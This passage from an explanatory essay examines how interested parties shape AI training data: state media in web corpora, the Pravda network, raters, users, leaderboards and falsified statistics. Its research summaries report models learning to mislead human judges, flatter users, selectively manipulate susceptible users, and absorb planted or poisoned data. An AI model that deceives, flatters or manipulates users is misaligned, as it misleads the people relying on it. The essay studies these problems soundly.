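An interested author's share of a corpus can grow if other authors withdraw, even if he publishes nothing more. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two corpora made from Common Crawl. They used the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets whose governments control what they publish from those with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

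Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of English-language state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The share rose in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones stayed about the same. From late 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute this second jump to publishers who told crawlers not to collect their pages.

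State media's share of all English pages in the corpus fell from 0.36 per cent in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025. Multiplying this share by the controlled share of state media gives the number of pages from controlled outlets per 100,000 English pages. The table also includes the result with State Media Monitor's older 2022 labels, under which the controlled share was 33 per cent in 2013 and 82 per cent in 2025.

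| State media pages per 100,000 English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 360 | 190 |
| Controlled (2025 labels) | 140 | 177 |
| Independent (2025 labels) | 220 | 13 |
| Controlled (2022 labels) | 119 | 156 |
| Independent (2022 labels) | 241 | 34 |

With either set of labels, controlled pages became only somewhat more common, while most of the independent ones disappeared. Controlled pages had been about twice as common in early 2017, at roughly 360 per 100,000, as they were in 2025. So the jump to 93 per cent came mainly from selective removal, as in the previous section, where newspapers block crawlers and the factories they investigate do not.

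Li and colleagues apply State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year. A Voice of America page from 2013 counts as controlled because State Media Monitor moved the US agency that runs the outlet from independent to controlled in 2025. Al Jazeera's pages also count as controlled, and the researchers don't judge whether any outlet's articles are true. State media are also only part of the news. Li and colleagues note that a share of news pages would be more informative than a share of all pages, but they don't calculate it. Commercial developers may also license journalism that the public crawl has lost, in which case their corpora would have changed less.

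### Languages with few other authors

State media supply a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. The last column of this table is the product of the two figures Li and colleagues report.

| Language | State media as share of all pages | Controlled share of state media | Controlled outlets as share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
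| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

A corpus with a large share of state media pages is not necessarily biased. In Māori and Nynorsk, all of these pages come from public broadcasters with editorial independence. State-controlled pages in a language may also come from several countries that broadcast in it, not just from the government that rules most of its speakers. But where one government supplies most of them, a model has few other sources from which to learn about that government. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be greatest when it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere.

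Li and colleagues found that 0.2 per cent of Chinese-language pages came from state media's own sites. Waight and colleagues searched a different corpus for official wording wherever it appeared, and found it in 1.64 per cent of pages. Counts by web address therefore probably understate how much official text reaches a model.

Volume can also matter in a language with a lot of text, such as English. Li and colleagues compared Russia with Ukraine using a part of the collection that had about 216,000 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian ones that Russia had annexed it. Training a model only on these articles would expose it to the Russian wording far more often, regardless of which description is more accurate.

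### State media as search results

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a system finds documents related to a question and gives them to a model with the question. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asking for example in Russian, Ukrainian and English which country Crimea belongs to. Depending on the test, the four models received state media either from one claimant, chosen by the language of the question, or from all the claimants.

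The retrieved articles moved the answers towards the claims of the country that published them. Answers differed most between languages when a model received one country's articles in English, which that country wrote mainly for foreigners. Governments may state their positions more strongly when they write for foreigners, or models may be more easily influenced in English, but the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

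Mixing the claimants' articles made the answers more consistent across languages but produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. Overall, state media reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and increased it in 2. Giving the models Wikipedia articles increased it in 7 of 8, as expected, since the answers were judged against Wikipedia. The models are from 2024, and Li and colleagues recommend repeating the test with newer ones.

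### The dispute over the Pravda network

So far there has been little need to assume that anyone wrote text to influence a model. Waight and colleagues say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to do so. The most disputed possible attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people seem to read them. One of the network's sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Some researchers concluded that the articles were meant for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

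In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) first reported. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites this result as a reason for filtering Russian state propaganda out of a corpus.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this interpretation. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, and found little evidence of grooming. They think chatbots cite the network mainly in data voids, subjects on which reliable outlets have published very little. One of the prompts they took from NewsGuard asked whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, and they report that it produced no references to the network. In a quick test for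 UTS (2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected that story as false and linked to fact-checkers.

Both audits are small, and the auditors chose their questions differently. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have spread, so its figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter them. Fact-checkers may also have covered some of the stories between the two audits, and the chatbots changed.

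If models repeat the network's claims because it has changed what they learn in pretraining, they should do so even with web search turned off, and sometimes on subjects that many other outlets cover. If data voids are the cause, the claims should appear mostly in search-based answers about obscure subjects.

Evidence from 2026 supports the view that data voids, subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, are an important reason language models repeat Russian propaganda. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of two models on such subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites in 70 per cent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent of its 128. In a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the Pravda network for only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako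 potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source, and 52 per cent rebutted them.

These rates range from 7 to 71 per cent, and much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked and counted. A chatbot that cites a false story in order to debunk it would count in NDR's figure but not in NewsGuard's. The groups that run such audits also have interests. GDI, for example, suggests a list of sites to exclude as a possible remedy, and concern about propaganda makes such lists more valuable. That is a reason to examine the choice of questions closely, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

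There is also some evidence that the network's text has reached pretraining data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit of Common Crawl that found text from the network, from the Russian broadcaster RT and from an operation close to the Chinese government. A major open model could reproduce some of this text almost word for word. As with the memorised Chinese phrases, the model was probably trained on the text, but this does not show how much the text affects its ordinary answers. Research that DFRLab cites suggests that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to compromise a large model's answers.

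Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans include imitations of Wikipedia designed for AI developers to collect, more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. If the documents are genuine, someone is now trying to do what the grooming theory describes, but they are poor evidence that it works, because a contractor has a strong incentive to tell its client that it does.

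The two explanations can also both be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that states may groom models by targeting data voids. Each page an interested author publishes has the most influence on a subject that nobody else covers, because a chatbot will find no opposing source. Mass publication may therefore achieve a lot on obscure subjects while achieving very little on famous ones.

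The number of people who see the results is much less certain. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplies the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news by the population, counting each user as one visit a month. It then uses the popularity of Google searches to estimate how many of those visits concern Ukraine. An error at any step carries through to the total, so the figure is a guess at the scale of the problem and can't show whether it is growing.

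### Authors with something to sell

Companies also gain when a chatbot describes them favorably. Waight and colleagues expect many kinds of publishers to try to influence models, to attract visitors and subscribers or just to be easier to find. They didn't measure this, but they ran a small test outside politics, on public health advice about vaccination in more than 59 countries. The results suggest that institutions other than state media can shape a model's answers, particularly in languages spoken mainly in one country. This influence may be welcome, since a parent who asks in Danish about vaccinations probably wants the Danish schedule.

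Commercial text can have the features that seem to make state media influential. If a manufacturer writes a carefully worded paragraph about a kettle and 300 shops copy it, a corpus will contain the same claims 300 times in almost the same words. Fake reviews can have a similar effect while looking like many customers' independent opinions. Removing exact duplicates would catch the copied paragraph more easily than the reviews, because their writers can vary the wording.

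New products also create data voids. In the first weeks after a kettle is launched, the only pages about it may come from its maker, the shops that stock it and reviewers who earn a commission on each sale. A chatbot that searches the web for an opinion will find agreement among these sources, but it is weak evidence because they all profit when the kettle sells. A company that writes pages specifically for chatbots to cite would succeed most easily during this period.

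Competition offers some protection that people under a state monopoly lack, because a rival has a reason to publish the faults of a competitor's product. But rivals oppose each other only on some questions. Two makers of water filters will disagree about whose filter is better, and a model trained on text from both may learn something from the comparison. Neither has a reason to write that most households don't need a filter, and the people who know this have little to gain from publishing it.

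## Paid annotators, raters and users as interested producers

Unlike most web authors, paid annotators and raters work with a model in mind, because an AI company or one of its suppliers pays them to. Most have no stake in which product sells best, but they gain by finishing quickly and by satisfying whoever checks their work, and a few want the model to behave in a particular way. Users who rate a chatbot's answers are unpaid, but they may still rate an answer highly because it flatters them.

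### How a choice between two answers becomes a reward

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows Katya, a former journalist who took work with Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. On her second project, she graded conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Developers pay for such judgements because a computer can test whether a program works by running it, but cannot test whether advertising copy is good.

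For preference data, a rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score. A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the gap between them matters. With no gap, raters choose A half the time; with a gap of 1 they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If raters prefer an answer for its confident tone, the score will reward confidence.

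Raters also disagree for honest reasons. OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building a large preference dataset, found that even trained annotators often could not tell with confidence which answer was better. Such disagreement makes quality hard to check. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference usually has no true label, and that the finished model's performance is weak evidence of any one annotator's effort. Companies therefore rely on reviewers and on agreement between raters, which gives a rater a reason to choose what she thinks the reviewer would choose.

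Suppose a correct answer should score 1 point higher than a wrong one. The table shows what a reward model would learn from different groups of raters.

| Raters | Choose the correct answer | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| All judge carefully | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% reverse their real choice on purpose | 68% | 0.78 |
| 40% click at random | 64% | 0.57 |
| All like the wrong answer's flattery, which adds 1.5 to its score | 38% | −0.50 |

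When some raters click at random, the gap between the correct answer and the flattering one shrinks, but the correct answer stays ahead, and a developer with enough ratings would still rank the two correctly. When raters share a taste for flattery, the ranking reverses, and collecting more ratings doesn't fix it. Careless raters do less harm than these raters only if their choices are random. A rater who saves time by always picking the longer answer teaches the reward model to prefer length.

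### What pay per item rewards

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid $1 a summary and expected each to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour, but a worker who could finish in one minute with a chatbot would earn $60 an hour. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an older study, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 per cent of the 46 new summaries. The sample was tiny, and summarising is among the tasks best suited to a chatbot.

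A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated AI use at about 30 per cent on Prolific, a platform designed for researchers. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing them the abstract as an image they couldn't copy, cut the figure from 28 to 16 per cent. The suspected AI summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones (40 per cent against 31), but they resembled each other much more. They may be better data for someone who wants good summaries. The older study, however, had collected summaries to find out what information people lose when they pass it on, which AI summaries can't show.

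In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and found that suspected AI use differed greatly between platforms. They counted participants as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or repeatedly copied and pasted text. By that measure, 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk were suspected users. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

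Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents that complete an entire survey on a person's behalf. They chose five tests that such agents often fail but people rarely fail, then gave them to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people who took the survey in person.

| Year | Where the participants came from | Task | Suspected AI use |
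|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summary | 33–46% |
| 2023 | Prolific | Summary | About 30% |
| 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey | 84% |
| 2025 | Prolific | Survey | 8% |
| 2026 | Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | Survey | 41% |
| 2026 | Prolific | Survey | 6% |
| 2026 | In person | Survey | 2.4% |

The studies used different tests and tasks, so the table can't show whether AI use is rising or falling. None of the researchers knew for certain who had used AI. In the newest study, some people who fail the tests may have looked up an answer without using AI, and the tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

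AI-generated answers differ from human ones in particular directions, so a larger sample won't remove the error. In the drone survey, about 30 per cent of the other participants wanted operators to delete their data, but only 11 per cent of suspected AI users did. In the newest study, respondents who failed the AI tests rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than those who passed did. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. Without the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

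The workers may not want any of this. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that the people who use such agents are trying to earn a few dollars. They may not save time either. Suspected AI users in the drone survey took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they wanted to save effort, or were doing something else in another window. Money still limits what they do. An agent built by a designer who knew the tests fully escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

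### AI use in labels and ratings

Much less is known about AI use in multiple-choice labels and preference data. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that most detection methods need text, and a rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits only a choice.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but about one in seven kept them without special treatment. Since 38 of the 100 had collected answers to train models, some AI-written answers have probably reached training sets. More than 44 researchers may have received such answers, since some could have gone unnoticed and more experienced researchers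 noticed them more often.

Commercial contractors also use AI to produce training data. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. One worker said that colleagues use AI "all the time", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, a summary of his report. Mercor, which employed two of the workers Cox interviewed, says that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. The workers' accounts show that the practice occurs but can't establish how often.

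Even permitted help from a model can change the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled text on subjective questions, some of them after seeing a model's suggestions. Their labels agreed more with the model's when they had seen its suggestions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was higher by 0.32 on average for GPT and 0.35 for Llama. Reviewing the suggestions saved no time. A developer who later tested the same model against those labels would overestimate its accuracy, because its suggestions had influenced them.

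### Whether pay spoils the data

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* that chatbots have only exposed an older fault in how data is collected. Data collectors split work into tiny, repetitive tasks and use money to motivate workers. Workers gradually stop caring and look for shortcuts, so collectors add more payments and controls, which make the work feel even less worthwhile.

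The psychological part of the argument rests on the overjustification effect, the finding that a reward can weaken an interest people already had. In a 1973 experiment with preschool children who liked drawing, some expected a reward for it, some received one as a surprise and some received nothing. Those who had expected the reward later drew less in their free time than the others, and judges rated the drawings they had made for the reward slightly lower. Santy and colleagues contrast paid platforms with Wikipedia and Reddit, whose contributors write because they enjoy it or want others' respect. They propose collecting more data through games, such as the ESP Game of 2004, in which players produced millions of image labels while trying to match each other's words.

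Very few people would label images of traffic lights for fun, however, so payment may not destroy much intrinsic interest in that kind of work. Experiments with paid workers have also had mixed results. *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (Mason and Watts, 2009) found that higher pay made workers on Mechanical Turk do more tasks but didn't make them do the tasks better. Paying for a completed set of tasks produced better work for less money than paying for each item. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for good work could improve quality on tasks where extra effort helped, such as proofreading. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews 97 studies of how people make decisions with AI and finds that only 12 discuss the effect of incentives, with mixed results.

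For the drone survey, Xu and Malkin paid the same $15 an hour on both platforms, so pay can't explain why suspected AI use was ten times as common on one of them. Differences in how the platforms recruit and check their workers seem a more likely reason. High pay doesn't prevent the problem either, since contractors on some of the OpenAI projects earned more than $50 an hour.

An hourly rate can also work like payment per item. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A rater in that position has a strong reason to choose an answer before reading both properly, whatever her hourly rate.

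The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Santy and colleagues make. How collectors pay and check people appears to matter more than whether they pay them. Removing pay would also leave other interests in place, as the unpaid posts of propagandists and fake reviewers show.

### Answers that please and answers that persuade

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in preference data. They took about 15,000 pairs of answers from a published Anthropic dataset, used a language model to describe features of each answer, and estimated which features predicted raters' choices. Agreement with the user's stated views was one of the strongest predictors.

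Another test compared answers written for users who held a mistaken belief. Anthropic's reward model scored a well-written answer that endorsed the mistake above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher almost half the time. Human raters sometimes preferred the flattering answer too. Truth still affected the ratings, but style and agreement with the user could outweigh it.

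Some of these raters simply made a mistake. A rater who can't follow a proof may pick the more confident one, though she gains nothing by it. One way to tell error from interest is to give her more time or a better tool. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people working with AI tools agreed more often with carefully checked reference labels than people working alone, especially where a tool could check facts. If help removes the error, the rater was trying to find the right answer and couldn't. But if she still prefers praise for her own essay after learning that it is bad, and doesn't prefer the same praise for a stranger's, she is rewarding the answer for pleasing her.

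Training can exploit raters' honest mistakes as effectively as their interests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. After training, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on questions about long texts and 18 per cent on programming tasks, although the models had not become better at the tasks. Nobody in the experiment had any reason to favour a wrong answer, but the models had learned to exploit mistakes that many judges make.

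Users judging advice about their own lives have a stake in what it says. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their lives, those who received flattering advice became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated this advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who collected their ratings would learn how satisfied they were, but would be misled if they used the ratings to judge whether the advice was sound.

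OpenAI has described what can happen when it trains on such approval. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after release because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in tests with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong. OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain. Its admission is still fairly strong evidence because it went against the company's own interest.

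A few easily influenced users may be enough to cause harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users rewarded manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everybody else normally. Quality checks on average users would therefore have missed the problem. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, so the result shows a risk in the training method but doesn't measure how common it is.

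Paid raters can correct for what users like if a developer tells them to. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) revealed a project in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT* reports that their instructions are to train the model not to be too agreeable or describe itself as if it were human. These raters have no personal stake in the conversations, so flattery addressed to the user should sway them less than it sways the user. But their pay depends on applying the instructions to their reviewers' satisfaction, so their ratings will include any bias in the instructions.

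### Raters who want to change the model

A rater may also care what the model does after training. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who choose their ratings to push the model towards their own preferences. A training method is strategyproof if honest rating is every rater's best choice whatever the others do. The paper proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that under one of them a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, destroy almost all of the model's value to the group.

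As a simplified example, suppose ten raters compare two styles of answer, A and B. Nine value A at 1 and B at 0, and the tenth has the opposite preference. A developer who estimates each rater's values separately and averages them gets 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B if the estimates are accurate. But the Bradley-Terry formula estimates how strongly a rater prefers an answer from how consistently the rater chooses it. A rater with a gap of 1 between the two values picks her favourite 73 per cent of the time, so if the tenth rater picks B every time, his estimated gap may be 10. B's average then rises to 1.0 and B wins, although nine of the ten raters prefer A.

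If the developer instead fits one reward model to everyone's choices together, each choice counts the same, and the tenth rater's trick only lowers A's share of the choices from 68 to 66 per cent. But Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that pooling the choices this way resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for each rival it beats. Under such a rule, a rater who likes A best and fears that B will win may gain by ranking B below an answer she likes even less.

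They also prove that any strategyproof method with k raters will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible result. Their proof uses a theorem from voting theory, which shows that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter's choice or ignore all but two fixed options. If a method follows only one of ten raters, that rater gains nothing by lying, but the result may displease the other nine. With extra assumptions about the data and the possible models, they can do better by using medians, which limit what one person gains by exaggerating.

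These theorems describe the worst case, and the proof of the danger doesn't involve real raters. Many contractors don't know which company they work for, let alone how it combines their ratings, so they would find it hard to plan such a campaign. One contractor quoted by IBTimes Australia, who had felt guilty about doing this kind of work, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. A few people like that would mostly shrink the gaps between scores, as in the earlier table. An organised group would be more dangerous because its choices would all favour the same political position.

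Users have more freedom than contractors because they write the prompts as well as rate the responses. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could change a model for everybody using only prompts and ratings. They trained models on feedback that included a malicious user's contributions, which made the models more likely to state invented facts or write insecure code, even in answer to ordinary prompts. But the researchers controlled the training. A company that uses only a small, filtered sample of its feedback might discard the malicious contributions, and outsiders rarely know how it chooses that sample.

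Some users have already acted against AI training. Santy and colleagues recall that users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, altered or deleted their own posts because they objected to companies profiting from them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this made any model worse.

### Votes in public model rankings

Developers also have a stake in rankings that use human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site has used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into scores. A high ranking brings publicity and customers, so a company gains when voters favour its model, whatever their reason.

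Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated that if one vote in ten came from careless or malicious people, a model could move by up to five places on the leaderboard. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated adding rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that a few hundred could improve a model's position. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, also ran a simulation and estimated that a significant change would take roughly a thousand votes.

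A few votes can change the ranking because neighbouring models often have almost equal scores. A model may therefore gain several places while its score barely changes, so readers who check the scores and their margins of error would be harder to mislead. None of the three studies shows that anyone has rigged the real ranking. The rigging study presents its results as a proof of concept, and real campaigns would also face whatever defences the site uses against suspicious accounts.

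A developer can gain an advantage on Chatbot Arena without any false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. If 27 equally good versions have scores with a random error of 10 points each, the luckiest will appear about 20 points better than it is. Publishing only that score is selective reporting, as it is when a drug company publishes only its best trial. New votes on the released version would remove the lucky error, but not the effect of voters' shared taste for a pleasing style.

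### What outsiders know about the raters

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reproduced some of the labellers' instructions and explained how the company had screened the labellers. It also reported a voluntary survey of their age, nationality and other characteristics, which 19 of them answered. Much of what is public about more recent raters comes from leaked documents and workers who speak anonymously because they fear losing their jobs.

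According to a document cited by IBTimes Australia, some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and 科技迷M reports Mercor's claim that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Katya was training a model for a company that her managers called only "the client". Her first project ended without warning within days, so she had reason to do as much as she could on the next one before it ended too. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports complaints that Mercor dismissed contractors and then offered them other work at a much lower rate.

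The companies have confirmed some details. Point.md reports that OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before raters see a conversation. It also reports that Anthropic has people review real conversations, but only from users who have agreed to it. The leaked material on Project Lily doesn't identify the model that the ratings train. These accounts also don't show how much weight OpenAI gives to contractors' ratings compared with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or how much AI-written work its reviewers miss.

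If a developer published its raters' pay rules and time limits, outsiders could guess the direction of some errors, such as a preference for answers that are quick to judge. To estimate the size of these errors, the developer would have to give a sample of the comparisons to people with enough time, the right expertise and no reason to hurry, and publish how often their choices differed from the original raters'.

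## How to detect that data have been bent by interest

Unhurried experts who gain nothing from the answer can check a rater's work by repeating some of her comparisons. Economists who study cheating apply the same idea to official statistics. Where no such check exists, they look at whether reports change when manipulation becomes harder or less rewarding. They also search the reports for records that cluster around a rewarded threshold or patterns that honest work would rarely produce.

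### Comparing reports with an independent measure

A government benefits from high growth in GDP, the total value of what its economy produces, and its own statistical agency usually calculates the figure. Satellites record how much light each country gives off at night, which tends to increase as the economy grows. These readings are harder to falsify than GDP, because an official can raise a GDP figure in a spreadsheet but would have to light up whole districts to raise the satellite reading.

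Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used light to test whether autocracies exaggerate. Comparing GDP with light directly would prove little, because countries differ in how much light a given amount of activity produces. He compared elasticities instead. An elasticity here is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1 per cent. In simplified form, his equation is

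ln(GDP) = β·ln(light) + γ·autocracy·ln(light) + other terms

The other terms remove lasting differences between countries and shocks that hit every country in the same year, so the comparison depends on how each country changes over time. If γ is zero, a given increase in light corresponds to the same reported growth under every kind of regime. Martinez found a positive γ. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the article, reports that he used 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true growth rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

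Small exaggerations add up over the years. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), used fewer countries and years and put the exaggeration in the most authoritarian regimes at 15 to 30 per cent. China's and Myanmar's economies more than tripled between 1992 and 2008 in the official figures, but grew to slightly less than two and a half times their original size in the corrected figures. Freedom House, which rates political rights, classed only 4 of the 20 fastest-growing countries in the official data as free, compared with 9 of the top 20 in the corrected data.

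The method assumes that, without manipulation, the link between light and GDP would not depend on the type of regime. Later work shows that the link can be fragile. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, found that the elasticity varies with the size of the areas compared, the period, the satellite and whether the areas are urban. Satellites mainly detect the spread of lit areas, and they pass over at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, so they miss most evening activity, such as a restaurant that stays open until nine. Gibson and colleagues also reran the best-known study of light and national GDP, which had reported that changes in light explained 77 per cent of the variation in GDP within countries. The software had wrongly included the effect of the calendar years in that figure, which was 21 per cent without the error.

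Gibson and colleagues criticise researchers who take an elasticity from one setting and apply it in another. Martinez does not do this, but their findings suggest that his result could arise without any cheating. In the United States, night-time light has been falling while GDP grows. If the same is true of other rich democracies, perhaps because they are replacing their street lamps, that alone would make the elasticity lower in democracies.

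Martinez tested many explanations of this sort, including differences in income, urbanisation, access to electricity and the satellites themselves, and none accounted for the gap. The pattern of the gap is stronger evidence, because new street lamps would not produce it. In Martinez's draft, the gap appears in investment and government spending, which statisticians estimate from the government's own figures, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys can check. The gap is larger in the year before an election. Among poor countries that qualified for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank's aid arm, it appears only after they become too rich to receive them and no longer have that reason to look poor.

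An average across many autocracies is weak evidence about any one of them. In May 2026, the Swedish government published an estimate of Russian growth based on night-time light. Ma (2026), in *Russia's economy is much worse than it seems*, described it as drastically different from the official figures. According to Realtid's *Stenergard*, the estimate shows Russia's economy shrinking by 8 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while Moscow claims it grew by about 13 per cent. If Russia exaggerated as much as Martinez's average autocracy, its true growth would have been nearly 10 per cent. Either Russia exaggerated far more than that average, or light became a worse guide to its economy, for example because cities dimmed their lamps during the war. Sweden has a stake too, since its foreign minister presented the figures while arguing for tougher sanctions.

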